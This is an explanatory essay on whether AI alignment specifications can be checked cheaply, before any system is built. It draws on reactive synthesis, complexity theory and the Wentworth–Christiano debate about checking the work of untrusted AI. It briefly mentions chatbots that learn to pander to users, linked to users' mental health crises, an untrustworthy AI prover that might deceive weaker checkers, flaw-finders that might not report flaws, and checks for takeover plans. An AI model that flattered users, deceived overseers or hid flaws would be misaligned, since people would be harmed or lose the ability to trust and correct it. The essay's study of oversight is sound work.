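# Can an alignment specification be checked without building a system that meets it?

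## What would it mean to check a specification without building the system?

An alignment specification is a precise statement of what an AI system should do or aim at. It can be a document in ordinary language, a score that the system is trained to raise, or a formula in logic. Alignment has several definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that much current research defines it modestly, as ensuring that AI behaves as intended.

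Nobody yet knows how to build a very powerful AI system that people can rely on to be safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, stated in its alignment team's 2025 research agenda that no known technical mitigation is reliable past artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that roughly matches human ability across most kinds of work. A smaller hope is that people could tell whether a proposed description of a safe system is right before anyone builds the system, and with less effort than building it would take. This hope rests largely on the impression that recognising a correct answer is often far easier than finding one. Whether that is true for alignment depends on what "right" means, and it could mean several different things.

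Engineers already separate some of these questions. Casper and colleagues follow a classic scheme from safety engineering, in which engineers specify the properties a system should have, validate that those properties are desirable, design and implement the system, and then verify that it meets the specification. Research on controllers for hardware adds a third check, beyond validation and verification, of whether any system could meet the specification at all.

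| Check | Question | Needs a finished system? |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance | Does this particular system meet the specification? | Yes |
| Realizability | Could any system meet it, whatever its environment does? | No |
| Validation | Does the specification match what its authors want? | No |

### One small controller

An arbiter is a controller that shares a single resource, such as a communication bus inside a computer, among several clients. A client sends a request signal and waits for a grant signal. Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, specify an arbiter for two clients in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. R stands for a request, G for a grant, □ for "at every moment" and ◇ for "now or at some later moment":

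- □(¬G₁ ∨ ¬G₂): the two grants are never on together.
- □(R₁ → ◇G₁): every request from client 1 eventually gets a grant.
- □(R₂ → ◇G₂): every request from client 2 eventually gets a grant.

Suppose an engineer proposes a controller that gives the bus to client 1 whenever client 1 asks, and to client 2 at all other times. This controller fails on conformance because, if client 1 asks at every clock tick, a request from client 2 waits forever and the third line is false. Model checking finds such faults automatically. As Finkbeiner and Klein describe it, the method takes a controller and a formula, and either establishes that every possible run satisfies the formula or produces a run that violates it. Ordinary testing gives weaker assurance because tests cover only finitely many inputs, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out in a discussion of AI-written code. The unfair controller would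 pass every test in which client 1 pauses now and then.

A specification can be unrealizable even when every line of it looks sensible. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) describes an arbiter with an extra input that opens and closes access to the resource. Its specification forbids any grant while access is closed. The lines do not contradict one another, because a controller can satisfy them all as long as access stays open. But if client 1 sends one request and access then stays closed forever, the controller must either withhold a required grant or issue a forbidden one. The paper treats realizability as a game in which the environment picks the inputs and the system picks the outputs. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins against every sequence of inputs.

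Deadlines can have the same effect. *DCSYNTH* (2019) includes an arbiter for a shared bus with n clients, each of which must receive access within k clock cycles of requesting it. No controller can guarantee this when k is smaller than n. For example, three clients that request access at once cannot each have sole use of the bus within two cycles.

A designer can repair an unrealizable specification by weakening what it requires of the system or by assuming more about the environment. For the arbiter with the access signal, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest assuming that access opens infinitely often, which makes the specification realizable. Solving the game cannot show whether that assumption holds in the world.

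Assumptions of this kind lead to some of the stranger validation failures. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012) describes an arbiter that must guarantee to answer each request with a grant at the next step and never to issue two grants together. It can keep both guarantees only if its two clients never make requests at the same time, so the specification assumes that they never do. The specification then requires that if the assumption always holds, the guarantees always hold. A synthesis tool, which automatically constructs a controller from a formula, produced an arbiter that permanently stops issuing grants once both clients have made requests at the same time. This arbiter conforms to the specification because the simultaneous requests make the "if" part false, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever follows. The specification is also realizable, but no designer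 would want this arbiter.

The original three lines also have a gap. Kress-Gazit and Torfah show a controller that ignores the requests and alternates grants between the two clients. Every request is eventually granted, so the controller conforms, though a designer probably wanted grants to depend on requests. They propose a tighter formula, in which a grant comes if and only if there was a request, and claim only that it makes the intended behaviour more likely. They consider a specification complete when every system that satisfies it is correct in the user's view, and say nobody can define this formally because it depends on what the user had in mind.

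So validation has no second formula to compare with the first, unlike the other two checks. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sorting program. The requirement is to sort a list, but the specification states only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a machine-checked proof will confirm it. The paper's test set includes 182 pairs in which the formal contract does not match the English requirement, yet the program in every pair passes formal verification. This kind of gap has already had consequences for users of AI systems. Casper and colleagues note that a chatbot that learns to produce answers users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions, and they connect such behaviour with mental health crises and suicide among users.

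The arbiter is an easy example in one respect, since its whole environment is a few input wires. Nobody can fully list what is in an AI system's environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) therefore splits the task into a specification, a verifier and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave. The guarantee is then that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. If the world model leaves out something that matters, the system can still cause harm even though the guarantee is valid.

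### Cheaper than building, or earlier than building

People who hope to check a specification "separately" from building the system may mean that the check takes much less work than construction, or that it can be done before any system exists. A check can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

A check can be easier than building a system and still require that the system exist. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute, but only after somebody has filled it in. Similarly, however easy it becomes to check conformance, the check needs a candidate system. We can ask about realizability before anyone has built anything, but answering the question may involve as much work as building the system. A winning strategy in the arbiter game is a controller, so a method that answers "yes" by finding such a strategy has also constructed the controller.

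A specification can, at least in principle, be validated before the system is built. Amster and colleagues strip out the program and keep only its contract. One language model translates the contract into plain English without having seen the original requirement, and a second model compares the two English texts, so the check doesn't need a program. In practice, though, omissions are harder to catch early. Kress-Gazit and Torfah observe that synthesis tools detect an unrealizable specification automatically but accept an under-specified one and produce a working controller from it. The designer often learns what the formula left out by looking at what the tool built, which is a problem for alignment, where the hope was to find such gaps without building the system.

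If a specification could be checked before the system is built, errors would surface before anything runs. Finkbeiner and Klein argue that in hardware, analyzing the objectives alone can expose conflicting requirements long before there is an implementation. Finding errors early matters more for a system whose first serious failure might be hard to reverse. Checking specifications separately would also let one group examine them while another works out how to build systems that meet them. UK AISI describes most of the open questions on its list as "parallelizable and modular", meaning that researchers can understand and work on each without waiting for progress on the others.

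Some specifications are already written separately from the systems trained to meet them. Constitutional AI is a method that trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) classifies its 58-principle constitution as a specification separate from the training that enforces it. Anyone can read and criticise the list without training a model. Proposals for formal goals take this separation much further and would define a system's aim entirely in mathematics.

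A check that takes less work than building the system is also useful because it reduces the need for trust. If the check is easy and reliable, it makes little difference who did the harder work. A buyer can accept a design from a contractor whose honesty is unknown, and people might accept a plan, a proof or even a successor system from an AI whose motives they cannot inspect. Without such a check, they would have to redo the work or take it on faith.

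### What counts as cheap

Computational complexity theory offers a way to measure how much computation a check needs. It studies how the resources for a computation, chiefly time and memory, grow with the size n of the problem. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of multiplication. The method taught in school multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. A search through every string of n binary symbols takes 2ⁿ steps. When n is 1,000, a computer can finish the multiplication's roughly one million steps in under a second, while the search would take longer than the lifetime of the stars.

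An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Theorists use this as their standard for efficiency. The standard is rough, and Aaronson concedes that an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps would be useless in practice. He defends the standard because polynomial time has so often turned out to mean "fast enough".

Four classes of yes-or-no problems recur in arguments about checking. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One of them is whether two whole numbers share a divisor greater than 1, since Euclid's method answers this in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits.

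NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether any setting of the many on-off switches in a logical formula makes the formula true. Finding such a setting may take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. A proof of this kind, such as the setting here, is called a witness, or a "certificate" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

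coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short, quickly checkable proof. Is the formula true under *every* setting of the switches? One setting that makes it false answers the question, while a "yes" has no obvious short proof. Conformance tends to be lopsided in the same way, because one bad run condemns a controller and a thousand good ones do not clear it.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Typical PSPACE problems alternate between "there is" and "for every". One example from chess is whether there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a further move that wins. The question of whether a controller can avoid failing for a fixed number of rounds, whatever inputs it receives, has the same form. Every problem in P also belongs to the other three classes, because a checker that can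 solve the problem quickly doesn't need a witness.

Theorists call the party that supplies a witness the prover and the party that examines it the verifier. The prover may have enormous computing power and may be dishonest, while the verifier has limited computing power but follows its instructions faithfully. Aaronson uses the field's traditional names for the pair, Merlin and Arthur, after the all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard and the sceptical king. In the simplest arrangement, Merlin hands over a witness and Arthur checks it. In more complex ones, Arthur may also question Merlin and judge the replies. In alignment, a capable AI would naturally play Merlin, and people, perhaps with weaker tools that they trust, would play Arthur.

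The last idea is the oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but cannot inspect. Theorists often count how many queries a task requires, because this is easier to analyse than running time. Aaronson warns that this black-box analysis is sometimes misleading about what ordinary computers can do.

Oracles let the mathematics include human judgment. A specification such as "give the answer that a careful person would approve of" contains no formula for approval, so a checker has to query an oracle. UK AISI models people as oracles in its work on debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Unlike a mathematical oracle, which is correct by definition, a person can be wrong, and UK AISI's agenda lists blocking queries that exploit systematic human bias as an open problem.

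## When is checking an answer easier than finding one?

Suppose we want to know whether any of the numbers 114, 187, 233, 298, 351, 427, 476, 538, 619 and 702 add up to exactly 2,003. Each number is either in a subset or out of it, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets to try. But if someone who already knows the answer gives us a witness, the subset 114, 298, 351, 538 and 702, we can confirm it with four additions.

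Computer scientists call this problem subset-sum, and the gap between searching and checking widens quickly as the list grows. A hundred numbers, each with thirty or more digits, have about 10³⁰ subsets. A computer that tried a billion subsets every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all, whereas checking a proposed subset takes at most 99 additions.

This comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because trying every subset is a poor way to search. A better method splits the numbers into two halves, lists every sum each half can make, and looks for a pair of sums, one from each list, that adds up to the target. The ten numbers give two lists of 32 sums each. A hundred numbers give about two million billion sums in total, which the same computer could list in under a month if it had the memory to store them. The number of sums still grows exponentially, but an even better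 method might exist.

Levin (2022) argues in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that common sense is an unreliable guide to how hard a computation must be. He gives the example of schoolbook multiplication, which takes about n² steps for n-digit numbers. That many steps once looked unavoidable. Andrey Kolmogorov posed the problem to his seminar as a challenge, and Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method. Later improvements reduced the number of steps to nearly n.

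The conjecture P ≠ NP states that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. Subset-sum is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of subset-sum. Many large instances could still be easy to solve, since the conjecture concerns only the worst cases.

Nobody has proved that checking an answer is easier than finding one. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin remarked that nobody had even shown that finding mathematical proofs takes longer than verifying them. P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find, was still unproved in November 2026, when Aaronson put his confidence in it at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% after what he describes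 as a refutation by OpenAI and Anthropic of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that satisfying a logical formula takes exponential time in the worst case. On his account, a gap between checking and finding very probably exists, but it may be narrower than theorists had assumed.

Aaronson's confidence went back up by one point when both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. Both proofs can be checked with little effort because they come in a form that Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step, can process. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked its proof. It adds that Lean does not establish whether the formal statements capture everything the paper claims. In the terms used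 earlier, Lean establishes conformance, but people still have to do the validation.

The person who presents a proof need not understand it either. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge admits he does not yet fully understand the code for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he produced with Claude. Mathematicians can still accept the result if the code passes the check and its opening statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis.

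### When the claim is that nothing exists

If the target for the ten numbers is changed from 2,003 to 2,000, no subset works. This is harder to prove. The two lists of 32 sums would prove it here, but the length of such a proof grows exponentially as more numbers are added. Some special cases have a shortcut. For example, if all the numbers were even and the target odd, no subset could work, because even numbers always add up to an even number. Nobody knows a shortcut that covers all cases.

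Claims that a plan is the best one are hard to check for the same reason. Suppose the ten numbers are the costs of ten projects, and a planner with a budget of 2,000 wants to spend as much of it as possible. The planner proposes the projects that cost 114, 298, 427, 538 and 619, for a total of 1,996. Anyone can confirm the total in a few seconds. The planner also claims that no affordable selection uses more of the budget. This is true, but confirming it means showing that no subset adds up to 1,997, 1,998, 1,999 or 2,000.

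"No better plan exists" and "no flaw exists" are coNP claims whenever a better plan or a flaw would be easy to recognise. In general, no short, easily checked proof is known for true claims of this type, and most theorists expect that none exists, a conjecture written NP ≠ coNP. Much of what people want to know about an AI system consists of claims like these, for example that no input makes it behave dangerously.

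Some claims of absence do have short witnesses. A prime number, for example, has no divisor except 1 and itself. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, points out that a computer can produce a certificate of primality that others can verify quickly. The post's second example is linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity under constraints that are all straight-line relationships. Its methods can also produce a certificate that a solution is optimal, so a phone could verify what a much larger computer found. In both examples, the witness depends on special mathematical structure. To certify that an AI system has no dangerous flaw, someone would have to find structure of this kind in the system or design the system to have it.

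### Turning a checker into a finder

For problems that do have a fast checker, Levin's 1973 paper contains a theorem that the checker is enough to build a finder that is, in one sense, as good as any. The method is now called Levin search or universal search. In round k, it runs every program of up to k bits and gives a program of length ℓ a budget of 2^(k−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the budget. The search runs the checker on every candidate answer a program outputs, and stops at the first one that passes. Levin writes programs in a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total work in round k to about 2^k steps.

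Suppose the best program for some problem has ℓ bits and needs t steps, including the final check. It gets enough time once 2^(k−ℓ) reaches t, so the whole search takes a small multiple of 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ depends only on the program's length, so it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. The search doesn't require anyone to know which program is best or to prove that it works.

But that constant can be very large. Trevisan (2010) notes in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that Levin search may be extremely slow on instances that a program of about 10 bytes solves quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, and 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. A machine that performs a billion billion steps per second would need about two weeks for each step that the 10-byte program takes. Useful programs are usually far longer than 10 bytes.

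Trevisan shows that if a cleverer schedule could shrink the constant, so that the slowdown was only polynomial in the program's length, then P would equal NP. For any logical formula that can be made true, there is a program with values that make it true written into its code. This program is about as long as the formula and prints the answer immediately. A universal search with only a polynomial slowdown would therefore solve every satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

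Trevisan also describes a variant by Marcus Hutter that takes at most five times as long as any program with a proof of correctness, plus an additional time that is exponential in the lengths of the program and its proof.

Levin doubts that the constants must be enormous. In the 2022 paper, he notes that human brains evolved for "jumping in trees", yet people proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they presumably have some efficient and fairly general way of guessing. He calculates that each bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so using a language suited to the problem matters a great deal. He leaves open whether every algorithm for colouring the points of a network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, can be beaten tenfold on infinitely many networks. He concedes that his optimism is "just a feeling". Human success suggests that good orderings of guesses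 exist, but it doesn't show how to construct one.

Finding an answer can be hard for two reasons. If P ≠ NP, even the best program for some problems is slow. When a fast program does exist, finding it by brute force can take far more computation than running it. A fast checker therefore provides a way to construct an answer in principle, but nobody could use it in practice.

Levin search runs forever if no answer exists, so it cannot confirm that a specification is unrealizable. It also stops at the first candidate that passes the check, even if the check tests for the wrong property. Given the faulty sorting specification described earlier, it could return an empty list.

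### Knowing that an answer exists

A third task, besides checking a proposed answer and finding one, is deciding whether an answer exists. Theorists call this the decision problem, and they call finding an answer the search problem. Deciding whether any system could meet a specification (realizability) is a decision problem, while constructing such a system is a search problem.

For subset-sum, someone who could answer the decision problem could find a solution with little extra work. Suppose an oracle answers only "yes" or "no" when asked whether some subset of a list adds up to the target. With the ten numbers and the target 2,003, we first ask whether a solution remains if 114 is removed. If the answer is "yes", we discard 114, and if it is "no", we keep it. We then do the same for each of the other numbers, using the updated list each time. After ten questions, the numbers left on the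 list are a solution.

For every NP-complete problem, too, a fast way to decide whether a solution exists yields a fast way to find one. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1992) gives evidence that this is not true of every problem in NP. Bellare and Goldwasser assume that, given doubly exponential time (roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ), a machine that can guess a witness can solve more problems than one that cannot. From this they construct a problem in NP for which no polynomial-time procedure can turn yes-or-no answers into witnesses, however a witness for that problem is defined.

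Bellare and Goldwasser extend the result to interactive proofs, in which the verifier may question the prover and accept a small chance of error. Under a related assumption, some problems in NP have no interactive proof in which the honest prover needs only the ability to decide the answer. A possible natural example is deciding whether a number x, which shares no factor with N, is the remainder left when some square is divided by N. In all the interactive proofs of a "yes" answer that they knew of, the prover must be able to factor N, and nobody knew how to use the ability to answer the question to factor N.

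An AI system could therefore correctly determine that an answer is "yes" and still be unable to produce a proof that a weaker party could check. Where search does reduce to decision, an efficient test of whether a specification can be met would also provide an efficient way to build something that meets it.

### A dispute about a program that halts

Alignment researchers often appeal to the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one when they discuss whether people could delegate work to AI systems they do not trust. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that this intuition comes from NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than finding among problems selected for easy checking.

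His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since a program that prints one word and ends is enough. Checking an answer is harder, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

A commenter on the post offers an example that is easier to analyse. A semiprime is the product of two primes, and a computer can make one by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second. Someone who receives only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it is a semiprime, because the obvious method is to factor it, which is impractical at this size. Anyone who also receives the two primes can easily check by multiplying them and testing each for primality. The two primes are a witness that the maker had from the start, and the product is hard to check because it comes without them. Similarly,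 someone who writes a halting program may know how many steps it takes, and a checker given that number can run the program for that many steps to confirm that it halts.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so it may turn out to be easier than it looks. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned of discoveries by AI companies that affect some encryption in use. Tangermann (2026) reported in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA, the widely used encryption system that relies on factoring being hard. If somebody found a fast method, the semiprime example would be much weaker, but the point about discarded witnesses would still hold.

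Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, replied to Wentworth that P ≠ NP "deserves a little more credit". She pointed out that P and NP are classes of decision problems, and that each decision problem can have many proof systems, meaning rules for what counts as a proof. Under one fixed proof system, checking may well be harder than generating. But if people can choose any proof system that accepts all true claims and no false ones, checking under the best one is never harder than generating. This is because, given an algorithm that finds proofs whenever they exist, the "proof" can be left blank and the verifier can run that algorithm itself.

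Kosoy calls this part trivial, and it saves the verifier no work, because the verifier repeats everything. She considers the substantial claim to be that, for some problems, checking is tractable under some proof system while finding is intractable under every one. Her argument answers the halting example as a claim about complexity theory, since Wentworth compares writing one program of your choice with judging arbitrary programs. It applies less well to delegation, where the people checking may be unable to run the algorithm that found the answer, or may have no assurance that it is correct.

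Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who first proposed debate, thinks that most people's intuition that checking is easier than finding has little to do with NP. He argues from ordinary experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to judge, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a halting program and receives one that is impossible to judge can say "try again".

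Wentworth answers that borderline cases are only one source of trouble. Checking becomes hard when the checker must handle every possible input, and harder when an adversary picks the input to fool the checker. A customer who rejects doubtful cases can still be fooled by one that looks clear but isn't. He adds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure.

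Christiano accepts the point about arbitrary software. He attributes the difficulty to the defender having to cover every place where an attacker could hide a flaw. But he argues that confirming a real vulnerability is quite easy once somebody points it out, and that AI systems could do the pointing out. For fraud, he thinks delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching it. That standard may suit work where a single failure is tolerable and the threat of discovery deters cheating, but it is much less reassuring where one failure could be irreversible.

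The two then disagree about how often a flaw stays hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. Christiano cites entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmless-looking code that secretly misbehaves. He found that laypeople could recognise the flaws he looked at fairly quickly once shown the trick. Wentworth doubts that the absence of harder examples means much, because people would mostly fail to notice them. He cites the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence for his view. Another commenter objects that juries may fail for other reasons, such as ignoring the official criteria. Christiano's evidence is more direct, because running a program can settle whether an alleged vulnerability is real. But it comes from small programs written by people, and he frames the question as whether a slightly superhuman AI could find harder cases.

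Even if he is right about this, a confirmed flaw proves only that a flaw exists. Before people rely on a system, they need to know that it has no serious flaws, and one commenter asks how a loop of finding and fixing problems would ever establish that. A lack of reported flaws is evidence of safety only if the flaw-finders are capable enough to find the flaws that exist and willing to report them. Some questions may be even harder to check. Another commenter suggests that checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE, the complexity class that includes questions about moves and replies in games.

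Wentworth's example refutes the general claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one, and his remarks about adversaries explain why a checker who must accept or reject whatever arrives can have a harder job than the maker. Christiano's customer has an easier job because he may refuse anything that comes without a convincing witness. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for what programs do, but this customer doesn't need one. Refusal is useful, though, only if some acceptable work remains. Programs that obviously halt are easy to write, and many of them are useful. Nobody has yet produced a design for a very powerful AI system whose safety is obvious in the same way, so a customer who insisted on one might have to reject everything for now.

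## Is it easier to check a system against a specification than to build one?

Checking an answer to subset-sum is easy because the claim is only that *there is* a subset with the right sum. Once someone names the subset, the checker just adds up its numbers. A controller has to behave well whatever its clients do, so the claim that a specification can be met has two parts: *there is* a controller such that, *for every* sequence of requests, the specification holds. The builder has to deal with both parts. Someone checking a finished controller doesn't have to search for one, but still has to cover infinitely many sequences of requests.

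This suggests that checking a controller is easier than building one, though harder than adding up five numbers. For specifications in temporal logic, theorists have worked out how hard each task is in the worst case.

### Checking and building in temporal logic

One line of the arbiter specification, □(R₂ → ◇G₂), requires that every request from client 2 eventually gets a grant. Finkbeiner and Klein explain how a model checker tests a controller against such lines. The checker looks for violations, which here are runs in which client 2 makes a request and never gets a grant afterwards. An automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states, can recognise these runs. Whenever client 2 makes a request, the automaton can either stay in its first state or move to a second, where it can remain only as long as no grant arrives. The model checker pairs the states of the controller with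 those of the automaton and searches for a loop that keeps the automaton in its second state forever.

The unfair arbiter described earlier has such a loop, in which client 1 makes a request at every clock tick. If the search finds no such loop, the controller satisfies the line on all of its infinitely many runs, even though the model checker examines only finitely many pairs.

The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, but a program can generate its states as needed instead of storing them all, so polynomial memory is enough. Model checking for temporal logic is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be solved with polynomial memory and is at least as hard as every other problem that can. Kupferman and Vardi's *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* gives the running time as linear in the size of the controller and at most exponential in the size of the specification. Checking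 a large design can therefore be manageable if the specification is short, and industry has adopted model checking.

Building a controller requires a different kind of automaton from the model checker's, which may rely on guesses about what will happen later. A controller must choose each output from what has happened so far. A synthesis tool therefore converts the formula into a deterministic automaton, whose state depends only on the past, and uses it as the board for the realizability game described earlier. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, attributes one exponential increase in computation to translating the formula into an automaton and a second to making the automaton deterministic.

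Together, the two increases can raise the running time to roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a specification of length n. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5, and a 309-digit number of steps when n is 10. Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) is the classic work on this problem. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) credits them with proving that every method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. In complexity theory terms, synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete.

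Unlike the conjectured gap between P and NP, the gap between checking and building here is proven, at least if we measure running time against the combined length of each task's inputs. Any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory can also be solved in exponential time, and some problems in 2EXPTIME provably take longer than that.

### When the design is much larger than the specification

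Finkbeiner and Klein question whether this comparison is fair. The complexity of checking depends on the size of both the controller and the specification, while the complexity of synthesis depends on the specification alone. Some short specifications require enormous controllers. Kupferman and Vardi cite a result by Roni Rosner that, for certain specifications, every correct program is at least doubly exponentially larger than the specification. Checking such a program takes doubly exponential time too, since the checker has to read it. They conclude that "in some sense, synthesis is not harder than verification".

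The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that checking takes less work than building in the cases that make synthesis so hard. If a contractor delivered one of these enormous controllers, checking it would take the buyer about as much work as building it.

Bounded synthesis, a method that Finkbeiner and Klein describe, limits the number of states the controller may have and raises the limit step by step until a solution appears. For a fixed specification, a computer can check a small controller in polynomial time, so the search for one is in NP. As with subset-sum, nobody has proved that finding a solution is harder than checking one, but the gap can still be wide in practice. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler note that there are on the order of 2 to the power k² ways to connect the states of a process with k states. With ten states, that is about 10³⁰, roughly the number of subsets of a hundred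 numbers.

The gap between checking and building is widest for programs made of several processes. Each process may see only some of the inputs, but the processes together must meet the specification. Namjoshi and colleagues cite a theorem by Pnueli and Rosner that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that meets the specification exists, even if each process has finitely many states. A computer can still model-check any particular candidate, so by checking every candidate in turn it will eventually find a correct program if there is one. If there isn't, the search never ends, as with Levin search.

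### Asking only whether a design exists

The easiest way to test a specification before building a system is to check that it is consistent, meaning that at least one run satisfies every line. But a consistent specification may still be impossible to implement. Consider □(G ↔ ○R), where ○ means "at the next moment". The arbiter must grant now exactly when a request comes next. A run with no requests and no grants satisfies this specification, so it is consistent. No controller can guarantee it, however, because the client can wait to see whether the arbiter grants and then make a request only if it did not. Pnueli remarks that a specification of this sort "requires clairvoyance".

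Researchers did not always distinguish between consistent and realizable specifications. Pnueli recounts that around 1981 Pierre Wolper and Allen Emerson, working on different temporal logics, both treated any consistent specification as realizable. Programs built on that assumption work only if the environment fully cooperates.

Designers need realizability, the stronger property, and in the worst case deciding it is as hard as synthesis. *Reactive Synthesis: Branching Logics and Parameterized Systems* (2018) outlines the proof, which starts with computations that use exponential memory and alternate between "there is" and "for every" choices. A procedure translates each computation into a temporal formula that is realizable exactly when the computation ends in "yes". Deciding how these computations end is 2EXPTIME-complete, so deciding realizability is at least as hard.

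| Question about a specification in temporal logic | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does any run satisfy it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does this controller meet it? | PSPACE-complete |
| Could any controller meet it? | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Could any set of separate processes meet it? | Undecidable |

The cheap question that needs no finished system is therefore the one about consistency, and a "yes" to it can be badly misleading.

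### A restriction that makes building affordable

Designers can reduce the computation required by restricting the form of a specification. The best-known restriction is GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has the form "if each of m conditions on the environment recurs forever, then each of n conditions on the system does too". *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) gives a method for solving such specifications in a number of steps proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of possible states of the design and each step handles a whole set of states at once.

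This is polynomial in the number of states, but each on-off signal doubles that number, so twenty signals give about a million states. The restriction also shifts some work to the person writing the specification. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) notes that translating its own specification language into GR(1) can make a specification exponentially longer. Still, engineers have used GR(1) for real designs, including robot controllers.

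Bloem and colleagues tested their method on the arbiter for an ARM industrial bus. Synthesis took a few seconds for two clients, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten clients was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size hardly depended on the number of clients. Deciding whether the specification was realizable took only a small fraction of the total time, and constructing the strategy took most of the rest, even though the two tasks are equally hard in the worst case for full temporal logic.

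ARM's helpdesk quickly found errors in a preliminary version of the specification by reading it. Bloem and colleagues call this anecdotal evidence that people without training in formal methods can understand such specifications. But they doubt that they would have reached a complete and consistent specification without the synthesis tool. In their experience, a mistake either made the specification unrealizable or made the resulting system behave nonsensically, though finding the cause was not easy.

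### Rice's theorem

The controllers discussed so far have finitely many states. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, which means they can express any computation if memory is unlimited. Rice's theorem rules out a general checker for programs in such languages. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

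The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a tester could always determine whether a program ever prints a certain password. Given any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P silently and then prints the password. The new program prints the password if and only if P halts, so the tester could determine whether P halts. No algorithm can do that for every program, so the tester cannot exist. A similar construction works for other properties.

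The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which can be settled by counting them. The theorem also rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for all programs. A checker can still reject whatever it cannot confirm, as Christiano's customer does, and programmers can limit themselves to programs that such a checker can approve.

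### Hardness results about AI systems

Several papers argue that checking AI systems is intractable or impossible. They make different assumptions and have different implications for systems that people might actually build.

The most established result concerns ReLU networks, neural networks in which each unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. In a peer-reviewed 2017 conference paper, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits makes such a network violate a simple linear condition. If we knew which units were on and which were off, the network would be linear, and linear programming could answer the question. But 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. The problem is in NP because a proposed violating input can be checked quickly, so the claim that no such input exists is a coNP claim.

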